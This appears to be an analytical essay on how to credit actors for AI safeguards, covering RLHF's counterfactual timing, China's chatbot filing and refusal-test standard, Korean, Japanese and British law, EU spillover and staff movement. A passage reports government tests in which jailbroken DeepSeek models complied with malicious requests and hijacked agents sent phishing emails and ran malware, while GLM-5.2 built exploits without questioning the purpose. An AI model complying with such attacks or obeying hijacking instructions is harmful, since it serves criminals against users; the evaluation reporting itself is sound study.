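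Christiano's answer was that his team did the work "before it was a big deal commercially" and that others would soon have done it, when it mattered. In the model, this is a jump in the rate at which others would produce the safeguard. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that others would have produced RLHF at a rate of 0.1 a year for three years, until chatbots became a business, and at 2 a year after that. An actor who produces it at the start of those three years makes it arrive about three years earlier on average, and most of that time is the wait for chatbots to become a business. If the rate had stayed at 0.1, the average would have been ten years.

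The disagreement is about whether the money would have arrived without RLHF. Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was a free chatbot that anyone could use, at a time when few people realised how good language models had become. He expected that a model trained to imitate good conversations would have had much the same effect. As evidence, he said he had seen only modest differences between a version of GPT-3.5 trained on examples that human reviewers had rated highly and one trained with RLHF. The critic thought RLHF gave OpenAI finer control, including over the controversial remarks that had made earlier chatbots fail.

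A few weeks later, Microsoft's Bing chatbot became hostile to users, and the critic took this as evidence that a chatbot without RLHF could not be sold. But that relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. Another commenter noted that Bing repeated itself in ways that older models trained without RLHF did not, which suggests it was poorly trained in general. On this evidence, it seems likely that RLHF or a close substitute would have spread within a few years of 2020 regardless, but unlikely that it would have spread within months.

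A second critic argued that Christiano's work achieved nothing if others would have done RLHF anyway, and did harm by making AI more capable if they would not have. Christiano answered that the main effect of most science and engineering is to make things happen sooner and in a different way. The reply is correct as far as it goes. T₀ − T₁ is almost always somewhere between zero and infinity, but the critic's argument allows only those two extremes. If "someone else would have done it" reduced a contribution to zero, nearly every inventor in Lemley's survey would have contributed nothing, and so would the people who made AI more capable.

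### When earlier is not better

A safeguard that arrives early may be a poor one. According to Lemley, the Wright brothers' aeroplane did not work very well, and the Wrights used patent lawsuits to delay the better ones that Glenn Curtiss and others soon built for more than a decade. Howells and Katznelson dispute his account of the Wrights. A weak safeguard could similarly delay better ones by persuading regulators that the problem is solved. Suppose a company's crude age check covers half of its young users from 2024, and the regulator is satisfied until 2030. Without the check, nobody would have been covered until 2026, when the regulator would have forced the company to cover everyone. The area between the curves is 2 × 0.5 for the first two years and 4 × (0.5 − 1) for the next four, or −1 year in total, even though the company was two years early if we compare only the start dates.

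Lock-in does not always work this way. Watt's patents on the steam engine pushed rivals to try other designs, and Lemley credits one of those with making steam engines practical. Some researchers worry that RLHF hides a model's faults by training it only to avoid answers that look bad. Christiano replies that developers would otherwise have covered up the same faults with cruder tricks, and that RLHF at least gave them a method that was cleaner and easier to adjust. If he is right, RLHF's early arrival improved the methods that followed.

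Saving time also matters more in some years than in others. Hardly anyone talked to a language model in 2019, so a year of refusal training then would have prevented much less harm than a year of it in 2023. The area formula can account for this by multiplying the gap between the curves at each date by the harm at stake on that date. Similarly, an early research technique is useful mainly if people can build on it. Christiano found this the most compelling argument against his own impact. Most follow-up work on RLHF worked poorly on models of GPT-3's size and began to work well only later, so researchers could have waited. He had expected some of it to work on models about a hundred times smaller than it needed.

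Finally, the same work may bring dangerous AI closer. If a safeguard arrives a year sooner and powerful AI arrives a month sooner, society still has eleven more months with the safeguard before it faces the danger. By the estimates in this dispute, the trade looks favourable. Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT brought powerful AI one to four weeks closer. The first critic estimated eight to sixteen weeks and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. But both figures are rough guesses about an event that has not happened. They also leave out the critic's worry that ChatGPT had set Microsoft and Google racing each other, which would make AI much harder to regulate. Another commenter thought regulation could become easier instead, since large companies often welcome rules that their smaller competitors cannot afford.

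## What do comparisons between countries show, China included?

Christiano's critic wanted an example of a company that had built RLHF without help from Christiano's circle. Comparing countries widens the search for such independent cases. If a safeguard appears in a country that the credited actor never reached, the actor was probably not essential to it. China is the obvious place to look because it has a large AI industry and few of the campaigners, lawsuits and regulators credited with safeguards in the West.

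### Choosing which countries to compare

The philosopher John Stuart Mill set out the logic of such comparisons in 1843. His method of difference needs two cases that differ in only one respect. If the outcome occurs in only one of them, that difference is the cause, or an indispensable part of it. His method of agreement needs several cases that share the outcome and have only one other thing in common, which is the likely cause. Political scientists later turned these into two ways of choosing countries. A most-similar design compares countries that resemble each other closely but differ in the suspected cause. A most-different design compares countries that have little in common except the outcome.

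Suppose someone claims that chatbots refuse to help with bomb-making because Western campaigners demanded it. A most-similar comparison uses a country much like the United States but without the campaigners. It supports the claim if chatbots there refuse less often or began refusing later, and undermines it if they refuse just as often and began at about the same time. A most-different comparison, such as one with China, can also undermine the claim, because if chatbots refuse under another political system with no campaigners, campaigners can't be necessary everywhere. But this comparison can do little to support the claim. If Chinese chatbots did not refuse, the reason could be the missing campaigners or any other difference between China and the United States.

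Mill doubted that anyone could use the method of difference on nations. To learn whether trade barriers make a country richer, one would need two nations with the same resources, people and laws that differed only in their trade policy, and no such pair exists. He also recognised that the same outcome can have different causes in different places. An American chatbot may refuse a request because campaigners complained, and a Chinese one because a censor would otherwise shut it down. The Chinese example then does not show that American chatbots would refuse without the campaigners, unless something like the censor would have acted in America too.

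### What Chinese law requires

*中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a lawyers' guide to China's AI rules, begins with the regulations on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022. These already covered algorithms that generate content, and they required any provider whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people to file its algorithm with the state and carry out a security assessment. In January 2023, regulations on AI-generated text, voices and images extended the filing duty to the companies supplying the technology. China therefore had the main tools for controlling chatbots before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so Western pressure over chatbots cannot have been the reason for creating them.

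The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) applied these tools to chatbots from 15 August 2023. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt companies and universities that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values", take steps against discrimination, and keep out content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image, advocates terrorism or spreads false information. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model through further training and report the matter to the authorities. Providers must also act against users who use the service illegally. Article 17 keeps the security assessment and filing requirements for services that could sway public opinion. The state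 can block foreign services that break the rules.

In practice, filing works as permission to launch. Baidu, the Chinese search company, opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the general public on 31 August 2023, two weeks after the Measures took effect. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 748 services had completed national filing by the end of 2025, 446 of them that year. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) adds 48 for January and February 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's next notice adds 72 for March and April, for a total of 868. The regulator also acts against products already on the market. According to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly bulletin, the first phase of a recent enforcement campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI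 products that broke the rules.

China still has no general AI law, although the bulletin reports that state planners want to speed up work on one. But an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added an article on AI from 1 January 2026 (Xinhua, *China approves amendment to Cybersecurity Law highlighting safe AI development*, 2025).

### The Chinese refusal test

A company that files a chatbot has to show that the chatbot is safe, and a technical standard sets out how. The original version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), came from TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards. The current version, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" means the standard is recommended, not compulsory, but its introduction ties it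 to the filing process.

The company builds three banks of test questions, updates them at least once a month and tests the model on a random sample from each:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated content, covering 31 kinds of risk | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
| Questions the model must refuse, covering 17 kinds of risk | 500 | 300 | Model refuses at least 95% |
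| Questions the model must answer | 500 | 300 | Model refuses at most 5% |

The third question bank stops companies from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything. It has to include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so a chatbot that refuses every political question would fail. The standard also bars companies from using a data source if more than 5 per cent of its content is illegal or "unhealthy", and requires them to keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords for spotting forbidden material.

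The 95 per cent mark is demanding, but it mostly covers risks other than those Western safety researchers write about. Eight of the 17 risks, including subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information, come under socialist core values. The other nine are forms of discrimination. One risk is a catch-all for other illegal content, but none mentions weapons, hacking or drugs, so a company could fill its bank of 500 questions without including one about making a nerve agent.

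The 2024 version came closer to Western concerns. It told providers to watch for AI that can deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and for the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. The 2025 version omits this general duty, which had no test attached, and moves the refusal percentages from the main text to an appendix of reference methods. The 90 per cent mark for content stays in the main text. The translators at Georgetown University doubt that China can enforce the stricter measures while its AI companies compete so fiercely.

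Crediting the Chinese state alone would also be a mistake. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei helped draft the 2025 standard, and Zhipu (now Z.ai) helped draft the 2024 one. These companies may have written down what they were already doing. To separate the state's contribution from theirs, an analyst would need to know how often their models refused before the drafting began.

### How Chinese models behave

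If the rules produced the refusals, Chinese models should refuse more reliably on topics in the bank than on topics outside it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has published evidence on this, though it gathered the evidence for another purpose. In September 2025 it used 19 benchmarks to compare three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

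NIST, CAISI's parent agency, announced the results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as American ones to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models.

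This is roughly the pattern to expect if Chinese rules had shaped DeepSeek's models, since the models repeated the party's view of politics and had weak protection against criminal use. There are reasons for caution, though. The 94 per cent figure comes from jailbreak attempts, so it shows that DeepSeek's refusals break easily, which doesn't mean it has none. The comparison of narratives covers what the models assert, not what they decline to discuss. CAISI is also part of a government that wanted to show American AI was ahead, and the announcement quotes the commerce secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

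Another problem is that CAISI tested DeepSeek's models outside the service that Chinese users get. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the testers locally ran the models' weights, the files that make up a trained model, instead of using the companies' own services. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so others can run them without any filters the company adds to its app, and China's rules apply to the public service. The test is therefore weak evidence of how often DeepSeek's Chinese app gives dangerous advice. It does suggest that the political slant is in the model itself, because there were no outside filters to add it.

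A newer test, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), complicates the earlier findings. GLM-5.2 was released in June 2026 and was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI gave it 30 cyber requests with a clearly malicious purpose, first plainly and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on it. GLM-5.2 refused most of them both times, and the jailbreak often made its answers less detailed. None of the public hijacking attacks succeeded against it either.

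Its refusals are uneven, however. It never refused when CAISI asked it to build working exploits for real software flaws in ten tasks that stated no malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in the test but much more often than the American ones. CAISI again ran the weights on its own servers, and it warns that anyone who does so can remove the refusals.

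GLM-5.2 and the DeepSeek models make a better most-similar pair than China and America. Both developers are Chinese firms that publish their models' weights and work under the same rules. If the national standard determined how a model handles hacking requests, the models should behave alike, but CAISI judged GLM-5.2 potentially more robust to jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. The standard does not require questions about hacking, so something else probably led GLM-5.2 to refuse such requests. Its developer, Z.ai, may have wanted foreign business customers, tried to avoid the headlines DeepSeek got, or copied the behaviour of Western models. CAISI did not investigate which.

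### Promises made under different politics

Chinese companies have also made safety promises similar to Western ones. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, signed AI safety commitments through an industry alliance, promising to red-team their models, set up safety teams, protect their data and be more open about what their models can do. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, published a frontier risk framework. Like Western companies' frameworks, it sets warning levels and red lines for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI. In September 2025 the cybersecurity standards committee updated its national framework for AI risks, which also covers weapons and loss of control. The concerns that were dropped from the filing standard therefore remain elsewhere in Chinese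 policy, but no chatbot has to pass a test on them there.

The dates suggest that Chinese companies copied earlier safety commitments. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, hosted by Britain and South Korea, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu, promised to publish frontier safety frameworks. The Chinese commitments followed seven months later. No American lawsuit, senator or newspaper forced Chinese companies to make them. But if the companies were copying, this is weak evidence that such frameworks were coming anyway, or that Anthropic or the British government deserves little credit for them.

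Some people also work on both Chinese and international AI safety efforts. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists a member of Concordia AI in its writing group, and Concordia helped write the Shanghai framework. The report's senior advisers include two scientists from Tsinghua University, and China nominated a member of its expert panel. These links make the Shanghai framework better evidence that the idea spread than that China would have developed it independently. The report also counts 12 companies worldwide that published or updated frontier frameworks in 2025, and notes that most such efforts remain voluntary.

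The promises also differ in strength from one country to another. The Shanghai framework came from a laboratory and does not bind the companies behind China's popular chatbots. China has frontier safety frameworks, but fewer companies that test their own products against published thresholds. Someone who claims credit for such frameworks in general therefore has a weaker case than someone who claims credit for that testing.

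### South Korea, Japan and Britain

South Korea and Japan are closer to a most-similar pair. Both are rich democracies with large technology industries and alliances with the United States, and they passed very different AI laws within six months of each other.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which parliament passed in December 2024, took effect on 22 January 2026. Providers must tell users when they are using generative AI and label its output. Companies that use AI for high-impact decisions, such as those about loans or medical care, must manage the risks and keep a human in charge. Developers of systems trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly 20,000 dollars, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

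Japan's law of May 2025 mainly promotes AI research and use. The government can investigate harms and issue guidance, and companies are expected to cooperate, but the law sets no fines. Britain has no general AI law. It relies on existing regulators and on voluntary agreements that let its AI Security Institute test models.

Here is who makes companies adopt each safeguard:

| Safeguard | China | South Korea | Japan | Britain |
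|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots refuse some requests | State | Mostly companies themselves | Mostly companies themselves | Mostly companies themselves |
| Labels on AI-generated content | State | State | Companies, with official guidance | Companies |
| Risk assessment by the developer | State, for public services that could sway opinion | State, for the largest systems | Companies, with official guidance | Companies, with voluntary government testing |
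| Filing with the state before launch | State | None | None | None |

Refusals, labels and risk assessments exist in some form in all four countries, which suggests shared causes. Companies everywhere want to avoid scandals, and a model trained on the open internet will produce abuse and pornography in any country unless someone prevents it. Filing before launch and compulsory refusals about subversion and the nation's image exist only in China, which suggests a local cause, a state that was already licensing and censoring the internet. Tests for dangerous biological and cyber abilities fall in between, since Western companies run them routinely but the Chinese filing standard does not require them. The EU AI Act also belongs in the comparison, but companies may follow European rules outside Europe, which makes it hard to compare Europe with places those rules have not affected.

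Comparing Korea, which has a binding labelling law, with Japan, which does not, could in principle show whether such a law makes a difference. If chatbots label their output about as often in Japan as in Korea, the law added little, but if they label it much less often in Japan, the law deserves some credit. For now, the comparison is unreliable. The Korean law is recent and its fines are on hold, so a weak effect today would not show that the effect will stay weak. American products such as ChatGPT also serve both countries. If OpenAI labels images everywhere to comply with the Korean law, Japan gets the labels too, and the comparison would show no effect even though the law caused the labelling in both countries.

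### How copying weakens the comparison

Chinese developers read and build on Western research, so a safeguard that appears in both China and the West may have been invented once and then spread. Chinese companies could read OpenAI's papers on RLHF, and the Chinese standard recommends reinforcement learning for fixing safety problems in a model. A model can also learn to refuse requests by training on another chatbot's answers, and OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training this way.

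A small model shows how much this matters. Let h be the chance that a country's own pressures would produce the safeguard, and c the chance that it copies the safeguard from abroad if they do not. The chance of finding the safeguard there is

P(found) = h + (1 − h) × c

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are two theories. Under the first, commercial and political pressures are strong everywhere, so the chance that China would develop the safeguard independently is high (h = 0.8). Under the second, those pressures are weak and the safeguard depended on a particular Western actor, so the chance is low (h = 0.2). If China were sealed off from outside influence (c = 0), finding the safeguard there would be four times as likely under the first theory, and someone who began with even odds should give that theory a probability of 80 per cent. But if China had a 90 per cent chance of adopting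 the safeguard through outside influence (c = 0.9), the chances of finding it there would be 98 per cent under the first theory and 92 per cent under the second. The same person should then move only from 50 to about 52 per cent.

If China lacks the safeguard, the evidence instead favours the weak-pressure theory. With c = 0.9, the chance of its absence is 0.02 under strong pressures and 0.08 under weak ones, still a ratio of four to one. So when copying is easy, the safeguards that Chinese developers did not adopt are better evidence than the ones they did. DeepSeek could have read how Western companies make refusals hard to break, but a jailbreak still easily got past its models' refusals. This is some evidence that ordinary pressures in 2025 were too weak to produce robust refusals of requests about crime, and so that the Western actors who produced them made a difference. However, DeepSeek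 may have lacked the staff or the time, and GLM-5.2 is a sign that other Chinese firms may be catching up within a year or so.

China's wish to control what chatbots write arose at home, as the 2022 regulations show, but the technique of teaching a model to refuse through human feedback came largely from abroad. If Western researchers had never developed it, Chinese companies would still have had to block forbidden content, and they would probably have relied more on the keyword libraries and classifiers that the standard requires anyway. This undermines the claim that no chatbot would refuse anything without Western researchers, but it is compatible with the claim that those researchers shaped how chatbots refuse requests, and perhaps which requests about weapons and hacking chatbots refuse.

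Dates can sometimes rule out copying in one direction. China's 2024 standard called for providers of services suitable for minors to let guardians set limits against addiction. It came 19 months before OpenAI launched parental controls for ChatGPT, and also before the Raine family's lawsuit, so neither can have prompted it. It has an obvious domestic precedent in China's limits on how long minors may play video games. Governments and parents can therefore want such controls for their own reasons, and it is hard to believe that ChatGPT would never have had them without the suit. But the Chinese rule doesn't show whether OpenAI in particular would have built them by September 2025.

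## How do European rules affect safeguards outside Europe?

The European Union (EU) adopted a general AI law, the AI Act, in 2024. Comparing chatbots in Europe with chatbots elsewhere could make the law look ineffective even if it worked, because the same few companies supply both and may follow European rules in Brazil and Canada too. This problem, called spillover, would also affect a comparison of South Korea with Japan.

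### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford gave this kind of influence its name. In Bradford (2012), *The Brussels Effect*, she argued that the EU exports its standards without needing treaties or the cooperation of other governments. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, lists five conditions a market must meet for its rules to spread:

- The market is so large that few global companies can afford to leave it.
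- Its government has institutions able to write and enforce detailed rules.
- There is the political will to make those rules strict.
- The rules apply to something that can't easily move away. Investors can shift capital to another country when rules tighten, but European consumers stay where they are.
- Companies would rather have one product for every market than a separate one for each, which Bradford calls non-divisibility.

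How far a European rule spreads depends mostly on whether companies use one version of their product everywhere. They may do so because separate versions are too expensive or technically hard to build, or because customers elsewhere would resent getting less protection than Europeans. Sometimes companies have no legal choice, since two global companies can't merge in one country and stay separate in another.

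Bradford claims that when these conditions hold, the stricter regulator prevails. But she observes that Western technology companies do not adopt China's stricter rules on online speech, because they want customers to associate them with European rather than Chinese values. A rule's strictness is therefore not enough to make companies adopt it if their customers dislike it.

Bradford calls it a de facto Brussels effect when companies apply EU rules worldwide without being obliged to, and a de jure Brussels effect when other governments copy the rules into their own law. The de facto effect can lead to the de jure one, because a multinational that already pays to comply has reason to lobby for a law that imposes the same cost on its local rivals.

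### Where spillover was likely

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, assessed the draft AI Act shortly before ChatGPT came out. In their account a company first decides whether to stay in Europe, and then whether to sell its European version elsewhere. In simplified form, it sells one version everywhere if

D > L + V

D is the cost of maintaining two versions. L is the revenue the company loses abroad because customers there like the compliant version less, and V is the extra cost of providing that version abroad. Suppose L is €10 million and V is €5 million. If keeping two versions requires training a second model for €100 million, the company will sell the compliant one everywhere. If it only requires showing a notice in Europe for €100,000, the company will keep both versions. L can also be negative, for example if customers trust a chatbot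 more when it tells them it is a machine.

Whether a European rule changes products elsewhere depends largely on how early in development the European version has to differ from the others. Tesla complied with European driver-assistance rules by restricting Autopilot through a software update, and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. A rule about training data could require a separate model.

Siegmann and Anderljung thought a de facto effect was likely for medical devices and other products already under safety law, and plausible for software used to hire or manage workers. They also thought it was likely for some general-purpose models, if compliance required changes to training. They expected the Act's bans to have little effect, and its disclosure notices to have only a weak one unless customers came to see these as a mark of quality. They expected big Chinese companies to be less affected,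 because most did not operate abroad and the others already sold separate versions.

Their evidence from earlier laws included a count of popular websites, 58 per cent of which offered American users the rights to have their data erased and to take it elsewhere, as the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires for Europeans. That count doesn't measure how many sites would have offered those rights without the GDPR. The two authors most expected spillover from the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, but those rules can't yet provide better evidence because the EU has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

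Whether a European rule protects people elsewhere depends on the safeguard. A company usually tests a model for dangerous abilities once, before anyone uses it, so a European testing rule would protect people everywhere. Refusal training is part of the model, but a company could adjust a version for Europe at moderate cost. Filters and notices are outside the model, so a company can switch them on for one region only.

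Siegmann and Anderljung expected countries that trade heavily with the EU to copy parts of its AI Act. They thought China was more likely to do so than the US federal government, though some US states might. South Korea may have done so. Its AI law passed a few months after the EU's, and its duties for "high-impact" uses resemble the European ones for "high-risk" uses. But Siegmann and Anderljung note that it is hard to tell whether a government copied the EU or responded to the same need.

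### How spillover distorts a comparison

Suppose a rule raises a safety score by 20 points in Europe and, through spillover, by 15 points elsewhere. A comparison subtracts the second figure from the first and reports an effect of 5. In general,

reported effect = true effect in Europe × (1 − s)

where s is the share of the effect that reaches the comparison countries, here 15/20 = 0.75. An analyst who knew s could work backwards to the true effect, but the answer is very sensitive to it. A reported effect of 5 implies a true effect of 10 if s is 0.5, and of 50 if s is 0.9. The comparison also understates what the rule did for the world. If a fifth of users live in Europe, the average user gained 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 15 = 16 points, more than three times the reported figure.

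Most statistical methods for comparing countries assume no spillover, and the error need not always make the rule look weak. It runs the other way if companies move safety staff from other markets to Europe, or withhold their worst products from Europe. Imagine two equally popular chatbots with safety scores of 80 and 40. If the weaker one leaves Europe, the average there rises from 60 to 80, although neither chatbot has become any safer. The table gives invented results for each case:

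| What companies do | Change in Europe | Change elsewhere | Reported effect | True effect on products in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve products only in Europe | +20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Improve products in Europe and partly elsewhere | +20 | +15 | 5 | 20 |
| Improve products everywhere | +20 | +20 | 0 | 20 |
| Improve products in Europe and neglect them elsewhere | +20 | −5 | 25 | 20 |
| Withhold the weaker product from Europe | +20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

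In the last row, Europeans may still be better protected if they switch to the safer chatbot. The comparison is misleading only if someone reads the 20 points as an improvement in how companies build chatbots. If companies withhold from Europe a new model with better safeguards than the old one, Europe's average is lower than it would have been, and the rule looks worse than it is.

### Products that Europe gets late or not at all

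In *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research group, examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of these releases in the EU and 7 per cent in Britain, relative to the United States.

tportal's *Zašto Europa kaska za SAD-om?*, a Croatian news report on the study, adds that regulation was the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases. Meta delayed or withheld 26 per cent of its releases in the EU, the highest rate of the four, and Anthropic's web app for Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late. The main obstacle was data protection law. According to Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, the researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused delays. Its duties for general-purpose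 models had applied for only the last ten months of the period, however.

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but had fewer delays, which the researchers attribute to more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance in the EU. The same law can therefore have different effects. Models that handle images, audio or live video also faced more obstacles than text models. If those products are the most open to abuse, such as making deepfakes, their absence makes Europe look safer.

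PhoneArena's *Apple says Siri AI will be delayed in the European Union* (2026) reports that Apple withheld its new assistant from European iPhones and iPads but not from Macs. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, which it said would force it to give rival assistants nearly unlimited access to users' devices. The article suggests that Apple may mainly have wanted to keep users from leaving Siri for its rivals. Britain got the assistant, according to ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri*. Anyone comparing phone assistants in Britain and France this autumn would therefore find Siri AI only in Britain, a difference Apple attributes to the Digital Markets Act, not the AI Act.

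### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, have applied since 2 August 2025. Every provider must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), these include cyberattacks, AI that escapes human control, disasters involving chemical, biological, nuclear or radioactive material, manipulation of people, and harm to fundamental rights.

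The Code of Practice sets out one way to meet these duties. Independent experts drafted it over about nine months, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to providers of the most advanced models. Companies that decline to sign must show in some other way that they comply.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign any of it, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list. A company may sign without agreeing with the Code. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that signatories could expect less scrutiny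 and smaller fines, and that the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

Nobody could punish a breach of the European rules in their first year. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict access to the European market and impose fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

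The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information later that month. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it sent one set to more than 30 companies that had not published training summaries, and another set about safety, security and outside evaluation. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on recent safety incidents, including what they had changed in response.

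### Testing for contamination

Before using American or Asian products to show what companies do without European rules, an analyst can check whether the rules influenced those products. One sign is the timing of product changes. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for the large models behind chatbots. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) set out 16 commitments for the most advanced models in March 2025. If a company changed its American products soon after several of these dates, it was probably responding to Europe. One match could be a coincidence, and companies that anticipate a rule may act before any of the dates.

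The training summaries are the best opportunity to apply this test. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* shows that many companies, but far from all, had published a summary before anyone could fine them. OpenAI had published one for its model GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the missing summaries appear soon after the August requests, enforcement will be the most likely cause. Comparing countries would still show no effect, because people outside Europe can read a summary posted online as easily as Europeans can.

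If a feature exists only in Europe, that suggests European rules haven't influenced it elsewhere. Since August 2026, chatbots in the EU have had to identify themselves as machines. A tester could open the same chatbot from a European and an American address and check whether the notice appears in both. If it appears only in Europe, America is a usable baseline for that feature, though not necessarily for anything else the company does. Apple's handling of Siri shows that a company can divide even a major product by region and by device.

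European rules should have little effect on companies with little European business. If such companies adopt a safeguard at the same time as everyone else, something other than the EU probably caused it, unless they copied their competitors. Z.ai has not signed the Code, but its GLM-5.2 model refused most of CAISI's malicious hacking requests, so signing was not necessary for that safeguard. This is limited evidence that European rules had no effect, because Europeans can download Z.ai's models too and the company may want European customers.

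The reverse of this test is to check whether companies with more European business respond more strongly. Suppose three companies earn 5, 20 and 35 per cent of their revenue in Europe, and their safety scores rise by 9, 12 and 15 points after a new rule. These invented figures fit a straight line:

rise = 8 + 0.2 × European share of revenue

The line suggests that a company with no European sales would have gained 8 points anyway, and that Europe accounts for the other 7 at the most exposed company. If all three had gained 12 points, the slope would be zero and the European share would explain none of the gain. But the 8 points might include spillover too, if companies with no European sales copied companies that sell there.

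Real companies fit this pattern poorly. Meta has hundreds of millions of European users and refused to sign the Code, while xAI, with a much smaller business, signed one chapter. Meta delayed or withheld more European releases than the other companies GovAI studied, so it may respond to regulation by holding products back rather than changing them. AI companies also rarely publish their European revenue from AI products, which is needed to calculate the slope.

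### Influence in the other direction

The Code may also describe what the leading companies were already doing. The European Commission calls the safety chapter's contents "state-of-the-art practices", and according to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, model providers took part in the drafting. Anthropic published a frontier safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Drafting of the Code began in the autumn of 2024, so the Code can't be the reason those frameworks exist. The AI Act could be part of the reason, since the Parliament's vote came before all three, but showing this would require evidence that the companies had the Act in mind.

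Safeguards would be the same in Europe and elsewhere whether the Code copied what companies already did or spilled over completely to other markets. To tell which happened, an analyst could check which companies already met each commitment in the Code before the first draft. If they all did, their practice shaped the commitment. If none did and they all do now, in every market, the Code is a good candidate for the cause.

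A rule that describes Anthropic's existing practice may still change a competitor that had no such practice. In that case, Anthropic deserves part of the credit for the idea, and the EU deserves part for making others adopt it. But the Code may not have been needed for this. Meta published a framework in February 2025, five months before the Code was finished, because it had promised one at the Seoul summit. The Code could matter more later, if companies want to drop their voluntary promises and the AI Act stops them.

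## What changes when staff move between AI companies and governments?

Many of the people who test AI models for governments used to work for the companies that build them, and some officials have gone the other way. An analyst dividing credit between Anthropic and the EU therefore can't assume that their ideas arose separately. If a company and a government institute have shared an employee and adopt the same safeguard, treating them as two independent causes may count one person's idea twice.

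### Who brought the practice?

Suppose a researcher leaves a company for a government institute, and both organizations end up testing models for the ability to help build weapons. At least three causal diagrams fit these facts. In each diagram, an arrow means that what comes before it helped cause what comes after it.

| Reading | Diagram | Company's tests without the researcher | Institute's tests without the researcher |
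|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | company's tests → move → institute's tests | Unchanged | Missing, later or weaker |
| Common cause | company's tests ← researcher → institute's tests | Missing, later or weaker | Missing, later or weaker |
| Result | move ← government policy → institute's tests | Unchanged | Unchanged, with someone else in the job |

A researcher who moves from an AI company to a government institute may be a carrier, who brings along a practice the company already had. The researcher may instead be a common cause, who persuaded the company to test its models and later persuaded the institute to do the same. Or the government may have already decided to test models and hired the researcher to do it, in which case the move is evidence of the policy, not its cause.

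The diagrams can also combine. If a government decides to test models, hires a researcher to do it and then uses methods that only she knew, the policy led to her move and her move led to the tests. The government and the researcher both made a difference. An analyst who compared only institutes with equally experienced staff would miss part of the policy's effect, because the policy worked by hiring those staff.

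### Britain hires from OpenAI and DeepMind

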